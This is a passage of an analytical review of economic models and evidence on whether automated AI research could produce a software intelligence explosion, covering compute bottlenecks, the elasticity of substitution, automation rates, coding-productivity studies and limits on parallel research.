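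There is some evidence against the raw-compute version. Whitfill and Wu point out that if it were correct, adding training compute to the regression should have left σ roughly unchanged, but σ fell from 2.58 to about zero. AI companies also bought more compute because larger models worked better, which has little to do with the price of chips. A regression that leaves this out will wrongly attribute those purchases to a willingness to replace people with compute.

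The other version has problems too. It fits 98 per cent of the variation, but training compute appears on both sides of its equation, because research compute is assumed to be a third of training compute. That assumption means the number of near-frontier experiments never changes in the data, and Whitfill and Wu warn that the estimate could be badly wrong as a result. Relative prices and training compute also rose together for most of the decade, so little variation in prices remains once the regression accounts for training compute. In their check with local wages, the usual test of whether the predictor is strong enough gives 125 in the raw-compute version but 9.9 in this one, and economists normally want at least 10.

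With only four companies, standard errors based on differences between companies are also unreliable. During these years, companies were replacing scarce people with cheap computation, but an explosion would require them to use cheap researchers in place of scarce computation. A CES function has the same σ in both directions, which may not be true of real laboratories.

### How companies split their compute

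The constant ratio of one third comes from a report in The Information about OpenAI's spending in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate for the same company and year, by Josh You of Epoch AI. He estimated that 10 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute went to final training runs and 90 per cent to experiments, meaning training that did not directly shape a public model. Cunningham and colleagues also cite similar splits for Chinese companies and for OLMo 3, an open family of language models.

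Experiments therefore use a third as much compute as training according to one source, and nine times as much according to the other. The sources may distinguish research from training differently, but that seems unlikely to explain the whole 27-fold gap.

If the assumed ratio were wrong by the same factor every year, the regression's constant would absorb the error and σ would not change, but drift in the ratio would matter a great deal. Suppose research compute in the invented example had grown only 200-fold instead of 10,000-fold. Compute per employee would have risen tenfold as its relative price fell tenfold, so the raw-compute version would give a σ of exactly 1. Experiments per employee would have fallen 1,000-fold as their relative price rose 1,000-fold, so the other version would also give 1. This would happen if final training runs took 0.2 per cent of a company's compute at the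 start of the decade and 10 per cent at the end, which is not absurd for a laboratory that began with many small projects. A few years of accurate figures on research compute might therefore improve estimates of σ more than a better regression would.

The split between final training and experiments also determines how much a company could gain by moving chips from one to the other. If final training takes three quarters of its compute, pausing that training would free enough chips to quadruple the compute for experiments. If final training takes a tenth, pausing it would add only 11 per cent.

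### Thinking instead of testing

Researchers at Epoch AI argue that a software-only singularity would soon run short of compute. They had no estimate of σ for AI research, so they borrowed one of 0.7 for labour and capital in American manufacturing and concluded that the acceleration would end before efficiency had improved tenfold. In his reply, *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson estimates that their σ would limit software progress to about six times today's pace if labour and compute are weighted equally. Other estimates of σ from the wider economy range from roughly 0.45 to 0.87, which would put the limit between 2 and 100 times today's pace.

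Davidson thinks these estimates are a poor guide. They typically come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied about twofold, while an explosion would change it by many factors of ten. They also measure the effect of hiring more workers, not smarter or faster ones. He cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if all of a company's researchers were as good as its best one rather than its median one. This is a small sample of guesses, but unlike the manufacturing data, it is about AI research.

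Estimates of σ tend to be higher over longer periods. Davidson, following Charles Jones, attributes this to firms eventually inventing methods that suit whatever they have plenty of. A factory might need decades to do this, but Davidson suggests that fast-thinking AI systems might reorganise a laboratory in days or weeks. They could also choose among several routes to better AI, such as improving the software around a finished model, and would need only one that wasn't limited by compute.

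To turn these objections into a number, he works backwards from the maximum pace of progress he finds plausible. He talked to AI researchers about what a laboratory could do with unlimited talent, such as designing better experiments, stopping failures early and optimising every layer of the software. On that basis, he thinks it implausible that the maximum is below 10 times today's pace and somewhat implausible that it is below 30 times, which suggests a σ between 0.83 and 1. This range comes from his judgement about the maximum pace rather than a measurement of σ. It also depends on the equal weights. If labour's share is a third, as Ho and Whitfill's figures imply, a σ of 0.83 limits progress to less than eight times today's pace, and a 30-fold limit requires a σ of about 0.89.

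Davidson says that, within his range, compute makes little difference until AI labour has grown at least a thousandfold. The next table shows a test of this claim with equal weights, fixed experiments and a λ of 1.

| Research labour multiplied by | Research effort, σ = 1 | Research effort, σ = 0.83 | r needed to keep accelerating, σ = 0.83 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 2.8 | 2.6 |
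| 1,000 | 32 | 10 | 5 |
| 100,000 | 316 | 20 | 11 |

He is roughly right about the pace of research up to a tenfold increase in labour, but off by a factor of three at a thousandfold. The last column is a bigger problem for him, because acceleration needs an r above 2 even at the start, and an r of 5 once labour has grown a thousandfold. Research could still become ten times as fast, but only if something other than the feedback loop supplied the extra labour, such as the sudden arrival of AI systems that can do the whole job.

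These thresholds assume that experiments don't get any cheaper, and Davidson's most important objection is that they do. When algorithms become twice as efficient, a company can train twice as many models of a given capability on the same chips. Both inputs to research then grow with software:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × F(A × experiment chips, A × researcher chips)^λ.

Here F is the CES function. If experiments shrink like this, doubling A doubles both of F's inputs, so research effort doubles whatever the value of σ, and the condition for acceleration is again that r exceeds 1.

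Scarce compute matters again if only near-frontier experiments are informative, as Whitfill and Wu's estimate near zero assumes. Davidson replies first that AI researchers may learn to extrapolate from smaller and smaller tests. Whitfill and Wu's model allows for this through a factor for how far below the frontier an experiment can be and still be useful. An explosion becomes easier if that factor keeps rising. Davidson's second reply is that over ten years the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's stock of AI chips, so the world could run fewer and fewer near-frontier experiments. If those were essential, algorithmic progress should have slowed, and he sees no sign that it did.

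Compute budgets support a similar conclusion. Suppose a company starts with equal spending on labour and compute, and compute per employee then grows 500-fold. With σ at 0.5, compute would become so abundant relative to people that its share of spending would fall to about 0.2 per cent. The actual share is closer to two thirds. This is good evidence against a σ as low as 0.5 for raw compute, but it doesn't rule out a shortage of large experiments, which may have grown so expensive that computing power is still scarce.

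Davidson finds the bottleneck argument unconvincing but still gives only a 10 to 40 per cent chance that effective training compute (chips multiplied by software efficiency) grows at least 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware.

### Gains that appear only at scale

Davidson's historical argument works only if measured progress came from new ideas. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, a guest post for Epoch AI, Josephson (2025) argued that the improvements that matter most for large models also take the most compute to find and confirm. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested a related claim by rebuilding older language models.

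Ho and co-authors had earlier estimated that training efficiency improved 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues took a small modern transformer, replaced its components with older ones and measured how much more computation it then needed to reach the same accuracy. Most components changed the computation needed by less than a factor of two. All the tested changes together, including the switch to transformers, reduced it by a factor of 7.9, although multiplying their separate effects would have predicted 21.7. Adding published estimates for better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens and models that use only part of their network at a time raised the total to about 76, which left a factor of 290 in the earlier estimate unexplained.

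They then compared designs at several sizes. Before transformers, the leading language models were LSTMs, which read text one word at a time. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as a transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a stricter one. By extrapolation, the gap was about 77-fold at 2017 compute levels and kept widening as training runs grew.

| Source of improvement, at 2023 compute levels | Factor |
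|---|---|
| LSTMs to early transformers | 352 |
| Better balance between model size and amount of training data | 3.7 |
| Improvements that work equally well at any scale | 2.6 |
| Total | about 3,360 |

The first two rows depend on scale and make up 88 per cent of the total, measured logarithmically so that each doubling counts equally. With a very small training budget, algorithms might have improved only about 20-fold over the whole period, less than the 32-fold improvement that Moore's Law would bring in ten years.

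So training efficiency can seem to improve every year because companies are buying more chips, even if nobody invents anything. In an example from Gundlach and colleagues, a series of ever larger models, all of the same design, gains 63 per cent a year in efficiency when measured against LSTMs but nothing when measured against an ordinary transformer. This weakens Davidson's historical argument, since measured progress could have stayed steady after experiments became scarcer, as long as additional chips kept increasing the benefits of old ideas.

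It also weakens estimates of r, such as Ho and Whitfill's 0.96 for OpenAI. Counting only the 12 per cent of progress that works at any scale would lower that figure to about 0.1, but this correction is too large, because a company with fixed chips can still use a new design at the scale it has already reached. The transformer was already worth a factor of 77 with the chips of 2017, so a company that never bought another chip would have missed only the later growth of that advantage.

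The largest model in the experiments had only 29 million parameters, and Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated from it to the frontier of 2023. Their totals are sensitive to how quickly LSTMs improve with size, and they acknowledge that more careful tuning might have made the LSTMs look better. They ran no experiments on data, and their analysis ends before reasoning models appeared. Their total is also smaller than the earlier estimate by a factor of 6.5, so other explanations remain possible.

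Gundlach and colleagues warn that an important idea may look modest or even harmful in a small test, so a shortage of compute could stop researchers from noticing it. Their own results are a little more encouraging, because an eightfold advantage is hard to overlook and they could see it widening in models that a university can afford to train. Their extrapolated 77-fold gain for 2017 is also fairly close to an earlier estimate of 60. Davidson hopes AI researchers will get better at this kind of extrapolation from small experiments, though Gundlach and colleagues already knew which design had won.

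### When algorithms outgrow the chips

Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme formula for capability, min(A, T) × T, where A is algorithms and T is training compute. It illustrates how scale-dependent progress could affect a software explosion. The next table uses made-up starting values to compare this formula with the usual assumption that capability is A × T.

| | A | T | Capability, usual formula | Capability, min(A, T) × T |
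|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| AI makes algorithms 1,000 times better | 100,000 | 100 | 10,000,000 | 10,000 |
| The company then doubles its chips | 100,000 | 200 | 20,000,000 | 40,000 |

In the last row, doubling the chips quadruples capability. Estimating algorithmic progress by dividing capability by compute would therefore show algorithmic quality doubling, even though the algorithms had not changed. If chips had doubled every year, someone using this method would report rapid, steady software progress and might predict that it could continue on fixed chips, when in fact it would stop.

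In this scenario σ hardly matters, because even if unlimited researchers could keep discovering better algorithms without large experiments, their discoveries would not produce more capable AI.

Cunningham and colleagues don't take the formula literally, and they give a reason for optimism about progress with a fixed stock of chips. Companies may have found algorithms that suit large training runs because they expected to do large training runs. If their stock of chips were fixed, they would have a strong reason to look for algorithms that make better use of small runs, as university laboratories already do. Nobody knows how many such algorithms exist, because the richest laboratories have never had to look for them.

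### Experiments that could measure σ

Ho and Whitfill call for controlled experiments in which companies randomly give researchers different compute budgets and see how much each group discovers. Other experiments would test how well algorithms that succeed in small training runs carry over to large ones, and how much of past software progress came from better data. If most of it came from data, Ho and Whitfill would consider an explosion less likely. They accept that some of these experiments are impractical for outsiders, since checking an idea at the frontier takes enough compute for a frontier training run.

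Cunningham and colleagues suggest randomising research labour as well as compute. Randomising people's labour is expensive, so they propose using AI labour instead. Their proposed survey, which asks managers about doubled staff and compute, would cost even less, but a doubling is too small a change to reveal much about σ. The next table shows how much research effort would rise if a team got more labour but no more compute, again with equal weights.

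| σ | Twice the labour | Ten times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.8 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 3.2 |
| 2.58 | 1.47 | 4.6 |

A manager would have to distinguish a 33 per cent gain from a 47 per cent gain to tell whether bottlenecks are strong or as Whitfill and Wu's highest main estimate implies. With ten times the labour, the difference would be obvious. Companies can run a trial at that scale with AI agents, though few could hire enough people to do it.

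The scaling comparisons by Gundlach and colleagues come closest so far to the tests of small and large training runs that Ho and Whitfill want. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues still wanted someone to run the trial with random compute budgets. They cite only one attempt to measure how far labour can replace experimental compute, by Whitfill and Wu, and call it inconclusive.

METR's NanoGPT experiment, in which an agent's progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending, comes close to testing this. But the spending covered compute for both the agent's thinking and its experiments, so the result can't show which of the two limited progress. Giving the same agent ten times as much compute for thinking, but no more for experiments, would measure σ more directly.

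## How quickly do the remaining human tasks disappear?

Even with enough chips for every experiment, tasks that only people can do would still hold research back. How much this matters depends on how long it lasts. If people do half of all research, σ is 0.5 and nobody changes jobs, the ceiling on research effort is a factor of two. If the human share takes 40 years to shrink to a quarter, the ceiling takes 40 years to rise from two to four. If the human share instead halves every year, the limit is only a short delay, because the ceiling passes 1,000 after nine years.

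### The case for extrapolating the past

In their private-business scenario, Jones and Tonetti assume that machines will at first keep taking over human tasks about as slowly as they have since 1950. The best argument for this is that the pace has been steady. Their estimates imply that machines took over 1.6 per cent of the remaining tasks a year between 1950 and 1975, 1.9 per cent between 1975 and 2000, and 1.7 per cent between 2000 and 2023. Personal computers and the internet spread during those years, and either could have looked like a break with the past at the time.

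Some of that steadiness may come from the method. Where records are thin, ChatGPT may have interpolated smoothly between the years it had information on.

The remaining tasks may also be unusually hard to automate. Jones and Tonetti think people will probably do some of them for at least several decades, such as helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building or negotiating a delicate business deal. In research, Charles Jones points out that people still decide which matrix a computer should invert and which hypothesis to test. If 5 per cent of tasks stayed human forever, infinite productivity at all the others would raise output only 3.6-fold with σ at 0.3.

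### What the critics think AI changes

Dominic Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) finds Jones and Tonetti's history of automation reasonable but objects to how they turn it into a forecast. His general complaint is that nothing in the model is specific to AI and that a growth economist would have recognised all its parts ten years ago. He was responding to an early draft, but his five objections apply equally to version 0.4.

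In the model, a single stock of ideas improves machines at every task, so nobody can aim research at whichever task is holding up production. But Coey expects companies to have a strong incentive to aim it there.

The model also can't represent AI that improves AI, because it puts all ideas in a single stock. A better training algorithm counts as the same kind of idea as a better tractor, and both speed up research only by making the economy richer. Coey suggests separate stocks for different kinds of ideas.

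His third objection is that AI may change parameters that the model treats as fixed. If AI helps scientists find and combine earlier work, new ideas become easier to find, which lowers β. If it helps them choose better experiments, λ might rise. Small changes like these matter a great deal in the very long run. In the private-business scenario, lowering β from 3 to about 2.85 would push feedback strength, Φ, above 1. But the rough formula for the time until income becomes infinite still gives about 350 years when β is 2.5. To raise Φ to its value in the computing scenario, AI would have to cut β by more than half, to about 1.4.

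Coey would also add digital workers, whose number grows with investment in AI, to offset the slow growth of the human workforce. Machines in the model can already replace people completely within a task, so a digital worker is in effect another machine. Adding digital workers therefore speeds up growth only if they improve or multiply faster than the machines already in the model.

Finally, Coey questions the assumption that either a person or a machine does each task. If people and AI do the hardest tasks together, better AI makes people more productive at those tasks too. Jones and Tonetti can represent some joint work by splitting a task into human and machine parts, and they told ChatGPT to split partly automated tasks this way. But the human part then remains a bottleneck, whereas Coey suggests that AI could make people more productive at that part.

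Coey concedes that suggesting extensions is much easier than building a model that includes them. He gives no growth forecast of his own.

The other critic, who expects growth of at least 30 per cent a year by 2040, disagrees mainly about dates. The critic thinks AI began to learn in a general-purpose way about a decade ago, too recently and on too small a scale to show up in Jones and Tonetti's data, which end between 2017 and 2023. The critic expects robots that can do general labour as well as a typical person by around 2030. A few tasks, such as dementia care or professional sport, might stay human after that, but the economy could expand without them. Other bottlenecks, such as energy, would then limit growth, and how quickly machines take over tasks would matter much more than how well one task makes up for another.

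The forecast for robots is the weakest part of this argument. It depends on rapid progress on software benchmarks carrying over to physical work. The critic cites some promising robotics research but no comparable trend for physical tasks.

### How fast is fast enough?

Jones and Tonetti's best reply is their computing scenario, in which AI breaks with the past. Growth reaches 6.1 per cent by 2030, but income does not become infinite until around 2060. Someone who expects an explosion much sooner therefore has to argue that tasks will disappear faster across the whole economy than they did in one of its fastest-changing industries.

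The earlier formula for growth with a stable capital share, 0.5 per cent plus x/(1 − σ), shows roughly how much faster automation would have to be. For growth of 30 per cent, the automation rate x has to be about 24 per cent a year when σ is 0.2, 21 per cent when σ is 0.3 and 15 per cent when σ is 0.5. So the second critic is right that the speed of automation matters more here than the exact value of σ, but 30 per cent growth needs about four to six times the computing scenario's initial rate of 4 per cent.

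That calculation also assumes that investment keeps up with automation. Automation spreads the existing machines over more tasks, so each task gets fewer of them. If robots could do every job in 2030 but factories had built only a million robots, most of those jobs would still need people. Growth would therefore take off some time after robots became capable enough.

### What AI companies report

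Chan and colleagues expect AI research to be automated before most other work, partly because it is digital and AI companies know their own jobs well. They cite two figures from Anthropic. AI's share of the code that the company approves rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80 per cent in May 2026. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August.

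The next table converts these figures into the time the human share takes to halve, assuming AI wrote 3 per cent of the code at the start.

| What people still do | Start | End | Time to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks in American private business | 67% in 1950 | 19% in 2023 | 40 years |
| Approved code at Anthropic | 97% in January 2025 | under 20% in May 2026 | 7 months |
| Anthropic's research work, except what AI completes under high-level supervision | 99% in March 2026 | 74% in August 2026 | 12 months |

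If the whole economy automated as fast as Anthropic says its research has, growth would far exceed 30 per cent a year as long as investment kept up. But the three rows measure different things. The second is AI's share of code, which could reach 80 per cent with people writing as much as before, if AI wrote four times as much as they did. The third covers only five months. Anthropic reported both of its figures itself, and it decides what counts as supervision.

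The 26 per cent figure matters less than how quickly it rises. If the work it covers accounts for the same share of research costs, even infinite productivity at that work would raise research effort by only 14 per cent with σ at 0.3, or 35 per cent with σ at 0.5, unless researchers moved to other tasks. If the remaining human share then halved every year for three years, research effort could rise to at most 2.8 times its original level with σ at 0.3, or 11 times with σ at 0.5.

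Whether that trend can continue depends on the remaining tasks. Chan and colleagues note that OpenAI's GPT-6 still fails some of the company's research debugging tasks, which experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. In some situations, though, AI systems predict better than human experts which research ideas will succeed. So AI may soon take over choosing what to try, which Charles Jones treats as a human task.

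OpenAI and Google have given vaguer accounts of their own automation. OpenAI reports that practically every part of the company uses AI assistance, and Google reports using AI in almost all coding, technical design and research ideation "to different degrees depending on the task". These statements could describe anything from a suggested line of code to a finished project, so they don't show what share of the work is automated.

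### From code to finished software

Outside the AI companies, the best evidence on what happens when machines take over one task comes from software development. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studies more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. It combines public records of the developers' work with Microsoft's data on who used its AI tools.

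The researchers compared each developer who adopted a tool with one who had been similarly active on the same date a year earlier, because a comparison group from the same year might have included people secretly using AI. The results below are for weeks 21 to 30 after adoption, when the initial burst of experimentation had passed. A commit is a saved batch of changes, a pull request is a proposal to add changes to a project, and a release is a finished version that others can use.

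| Output | Autocomplete | Agents working alongside the developer | All tools, including autonomous agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +228% | +741% | 17.3-fold |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | 3.9-fold |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | 2.8-fold |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | 2.5-fold |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | 1.5-fold |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | 1.3-fold |

Commits therefore rose by 180 per cent and releases by 30 per cent. The last column adds up the tools' effects on different groups of developers, so it doesn't describe any one group that adopted every tool.

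The large gain in commits is hard to attribute only to developers adopting agents just as they become busy. Demirer and colleagues checked for this by running the same test on two tools without AI. A paid GitHub subscription had no lasting effect on commits, and Docker, a tool for packaging software, raised them by 23 per cent. Agents working alongside developers raised them by 109 per cent.

The release figure is less certain. The analysis excludes most developers because they had published no releases before adopting AI. The increase in releases was 29 per cent for Claude Code but close to zero for GitHub's agent and OpenAI's Codex. Releases also rose gradually, so 30 weeks may be too short to capture all the software that will eventually come from the extra code. Each release counts once regardless of its size, so the figure would miss any increase in how much each release contains.

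The number of new apps has risen since mid-2025 in three of four app marketplaces and changed little in the fourth, SourceForge. Total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase in any of the four, which suggests that release counts are not missing a boom in larger or better apps. The new apps may be poor, or users may need time to find them. If finding them is the problem, people's attention is another bottleneck, which writing code faster won't relieve.

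Demirer and colleagues interpret the shrinking gains as evidence of human bottlenecks in later stages, such as reviewing pull requests. They estimate a σ of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort.

### A company that ran short of reviewers

Companies have a reason to automate or avoid human review if it holds up production, as Coey would predict. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed one company while this happened. In June 2025, its chief technology officer asked for twice as many merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company set no spending limits on AI coding tools, which makes it an unusually favourable case.

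The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a factor of 2.09. To separate AI's contribution from other changes at the company, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI with other developers' output in the same months. Their main estimate is a 1.46-fold gain. Developers chose when to start using AI, so the size of the effect remains uncertain. Other methods give smaller average effects.

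By the end, the company labelled about 90 per cent of its pull requests as written by AI. That leaves roughly four a month per developer without the label, down from about 21. So at this company, AI took over most of the code writing that people had been doing, as well as adding more code.

Review became the bottleneck. The number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold but the number of reviewers only 1.5-fold.

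| Share of pull requests | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with written comments | 39% | 21% |
| Automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The number of pull requests that received written human comments still rose about 1.7-fold, only slightly more than the number of reviewers. Each reviewer did about as much careful reviewing as before, and the company stopped requiring careful review for a growing share of the code. If it had required written human comments on 39 per cent of pull requests, output could have risen only about 1.7-fold instead of 3.1-fold.

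So a human task that might have held back production for decades in a growth model became partly optional within a year. But companies can drop a human task either because a machine does it equally well or because they decide to do without it. The company's rates of reversed changes did not rise, which is mildly reassuring, although these rates miss many security flaws and maintenance problems. He and colleagues conclude only that they found no sudden drop in quality.

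Open-source AI projects show a smaller shift. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) analysed code from 224 organisations. People other than the author reviewed about 80 per cent of pull requests without signs of AI use, a rate that has hardly changed since early 2024. The rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for pull requests with signs of AI use, but weighting the results by contributor removes this gap. Among "fleet operators", apparently people who run many AI agents at once, the review rate fell from about 50 per cent to below 30 per cent. These contributors already received less review than others before such agents became common, so the fall in their rate is more informative than the difference between them and other contributors.

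Many reviewers also use AI for help but still make the decision themselves. In the survey for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79 per cent of developers used AI to understand pull requests or guide their review, while 13 to 23 per cent let it write review comments autonomously. Coey says the model leaves out this kind of joint work.

How fast such changes spread depends partly on where the gains come from. A better model reaches every customer at once, but new habits and review systems spread company by company. A study by He and colleagues found that a developer's output rose by about 12 per cent when they started using AI, then kept growing with use, which suggests that people and companies need time to adapt. Demirer and colleagues attribute most of the later growth in their data to better models, because early users of Claude Code gained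 sharply after Anthropic released Opus 4.5. Neither analysis can fully separate the two explanations, since developers were gaining experience while the models were improving.

### One result, many values of σ

Results like these are consistent with a wide range of values for σ. If coding rises 2.8-fold and releases only 1.3-fold, coding and the other work of making software could be strong complements. But coding might also be a small part of that work, in which case output would rise only a little whatever the value of σ.

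The earlier formula for machines with a finite speed shows how serious this problem is. If s is coding's share of the cost of producing software before AI, and effort in the later stages stays the same, then

1.3 = [(1 − s) + s × 2.8^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

Solving for s gives

s = (1.3^ρ − 1)/(2.8^ρ − 1).

With σ at 0.5, ρ is −1, so s is (0.769 − 1)/(0.357 − 1), or 36 per cent. Other values of σ fit the same two numbers equally well with a different cost share. The last two columns show the prediction for each combination of σ and cost share if coding improves further.

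| σ | Coding's cost share that fits the data | Releases if coding becomes 10 times as productive | Releases if coding becomes infinitely productive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 57% | 1.33-fold | 1.33-fold |
| 0.5 | 36% | 1.48-fold | 1.56-fold |
| 0.75 | 29% | 1.65-fold | 2.8-fold |
| 1 | 25% | 1.80-fold | no limit |
| 2 | 21% | 2.1-fold | no limit |

The data on commits and releases fit both the first row and the last. In the first, developers have already received almost all the benefit that better coding tools can give them. In the last, coding and the later stages are substitutes, so there is no bottleneck.

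The choice of measure adds to the uncertainty. Measured in lines of code, coding output rose 17-fold instead of 2.8-fold, and at σ = 1 the cost share that fits the observed 1.3-fold gain in releases falls from 25 to 9 per cent. If developers shifted some of the time they saved to review, releases should have risen by more than the formula predicts, so the observed gain would imply a lower σ for any given cost share.

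Demirer and colleagues measure output at six stages, so they have more than two numbers to work with. If σ and the cost share are the same at every stage, their model predicts that the fraction of the gain surviving each stage, measured logarithmically, should rise along the chain when σ is below 1, stay constant when it is 1, and fall when it is above 1. For autocomplete, the fractions calculated from their estimates are 35, 75, 34, 122 and 76 per cent. They rise overall, which fits a σ below 1, but very irregularly. Cost shares may also differ between stages, so a small fraction could instead mean that the earlier stage accounts for little of the cost at that point. The σ estimate of 0.25 is therefore plausible, but it depends on how the model separates σ from the cost shares.

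Even a precise estimate of σ for software would not settle the argument about research, because reviewing code differs from choosing a hypothesis or running a clinical trial. Demirer and colleagues warn that their estimates may not apply outside software.

### Hours, tasks and dates

The worked example is missing coding's share of development costs before developers adopted AI. A company could calculate this from wages and records of the hours its developers spent on coding, review, testing and release. If coding made up 36 per cent of the cost, σ would be about 0.5, compared with about 1 if it made up 25 per cent. The share would have to be accurate to within a few percentage points, because a small difference determines whether there is a ceiling.

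A randomised trial could check the answer if it varied review time as well as AI tools. Some teams would get only much better coding tools, and others only more review time. If more review time raised the amount of finished software much more than better tools did, this would be direct evidence that review is a bottleneck.

Estimating the speed of automation requires a different record. A company should keep a fixed list of tasks and record every few months how many hours people spend on each one. For every task that people no longer do themselves, the company should say whether AI now does it equally well, whether people still supervise the AI, or whether the company has stopped doing the task. Anthropic's 26 per cent would be more informative if outsiders could see which tasks it covers and how many hours they used to take people.

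Chan and colleagues say there are no empirical data on which research tasks will remain hard to automate or how much those tasks would slow progress. They want governments to consider requiring AI companies to report to officials and outside auditors what fraction of research contributions AI produces. Such a requirement would at least make figures from different companies comparable.

In the wider economy, even a large increase in the rate of automation would be hard to see at first. Suppose the share of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year had quadrupled in 2023, from 1.7 to about 7 per cent. People would now do about 15 per cent of all tasks instead of 18 per cent, and ChatGPT's historical estimates are probably too rough to detect that difference. By 2030, people would do 11 per cent instead of 17 per cent.

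## Do formulas fitted to slow growth hold for fast growth?

The number of American researchers took seven decades to grow 100-fold. According to Chan and colleagues, once AI does all of AI research, the automated workforce could grow 100-fold in months or years, even if software improved no faster than it does now. They warn that the usual equations may not hold for such large amounts of research labour, because economists have checked them only against growth of a few per cent a year.

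Data from AI companies cover faster growth, but only growth in which staff and chips increased together.

More than one growth equation fits the historical record. As *second wave endogenous growth models and automation* explains, the population grew over the past century and a rising share of it did research, yet economic growth did not speed up. Growth theorists have two main explanations. One is that ideas get harder to find, which is what a positive β means. The other is that researchers spread out over a growing range of products, so each product gets no more attention than before. These explanations may give different predictions for a world with thousands of times as many researchers.

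### From thousands of researchers to millions

If λ is constant, doubling the number of researchers speeds up discovery by the same proportion however many there already are. Suppose a company replaced 2,000 human researchers with 20 million equally good AI systems, which is Chan and colleagues' central estimate for OpenAI. With their λ of 1.40, research would become about 400,000 times as fast. Software, which now doubles every 4.5 months, would double in half a minute. Even with λ at 0.5, it would double in a day and a half.

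Modellers expect a far smaller speed-up than this. Forethought's range for the initial speed-up is 2 to 32 times, which corresponds to a λ between 0.08 and 0.38 for the same jump in numbers. Scarce chips could explain part of the difference. A λ that fits gradual growth can therefore be far too high for a sudden jump.

The assumption that σ is constant is just as doubtful. Suppose labour and chips start with equal cost shares, the number of chips stays fixed, and σ is 1 until research labour has grown tenfold but 0.5 after that. Research effort would level off at 6.3 times its initial level. An estimate from the first tenfold increase would put σ at 1, which implies no ceiling.

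The list of tasks may also change. Jones and Tonetti treat new kinds of work as new ways of doing old tasks, which is reasonable for farming. But a huge AI workforce could create essential work that hardly exists today, such as stopping a million researchers from repeating one another's experiments.

### Research that can't happen all at once

Phil Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, summarises his paper *The Bounded Parallelizability of R&D* in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026). He imagines trying to double a robot factory's productivity. No number of today's engineers could do this in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over.

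The standard equation allows for some of this if λ is below 1, but under it a large enough team can still make progress at any speed. Trammell argues that today's tools limit how much research effort can be used at once. He calls whatever raises this limit "parallelization technology". One example is Anthropic's agent teams, which let a single project use more computing power at once by coordinating many AI agents.

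A simple way to add this limit to the idea production function is

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × min(E, P)^λ,

where P is the largest research effort that can be useful at one time. If E is smaller than P, nothing changes. If E is larger, the extra researchers contribute nothing.

The limit exists partly because training runs and experiments contain long chains of calculations, each of which needs the result of the one before. More chips let a company run more experiments at once, but they don't shorten these chains. A company also can't avoid the chains by building every possible model and picking the best. Trammell calculates that just storing every possible model with 10 trillion parameters would take a device so large that light would need far longer than the age of the universe to cross it.

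Coordination is the other reason. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) cites Brooks's law, a rule from software engineering that communication overhead grows with the square of a team's size. Ten people form 45 pairs, while a million AI researchers would form about 500 billion. AI systems should be easier to coordinate than people, since new copies can start with the same knowledge and read each other's experiment logs without any training. Trammell therefore expects P to jump when machines take over research. After that, further increases in P would require research.

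He describes three possibilities. If P grows at least as fast as the AI workforce, the usual results hold. If it grows more slowly but still fast enough for an explosion, the explosion happens later. If it grows just fast enough to offset the rising difficulty of finding ideas, automation may raise the growth rate, but growth does not keep accelerating.

In the simple equation, the dividing line is P rising by a factor of 2^(1/r) each time software doubles. The table's illustrative results use Chan and colleagues' λ of 1.40 and β of 1.01, and assume that AI does all the research and that P equals the AI workforce at the start.

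| Rise in P with each doubling of software | AI researchers with useful work once software is 1,000 times better | Pace of progress by then, relative to the start |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 100% | 15 |
| 1.8-fold | 35% | 3.5 |
| 1.65-fold | 15% | 1 |
| 1.4-fold | 3% | 0.1 |

An explosion can therefore continue while most AI researchers have nothing useful to do, as long as the idle share does not grow too quickly. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) derives the same dividing line for a company that moves a growing share of its AI researchers to other work, such as safety. Moving a constant share only delays the explosion. With λ at 1.40, moving half of the researchers makes the singularity take 2.6 times as long to arrive.

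Trammell still thinks that automating research will probably cause a technological explosion. He believes that a shortage of researchers usually mattered more in the past than the difficulty of using them all at once. AI could also speed up research without adding researchers, for example if each system became more intelligent or if developers made the systems think more differently from one another. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

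### How long each round takes

The standard equation also leaves out the delay between an improvement and its effect on research. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord defines "generation time" as the time from when an AI system starts work on an improvement to when the improved system can start on the next one.

If every round takes the same time, output can't become infinite by any date, because only a limited number of rounds fit in before then and each adds a finite amount, however large. Growth can still be much faster than exponential.

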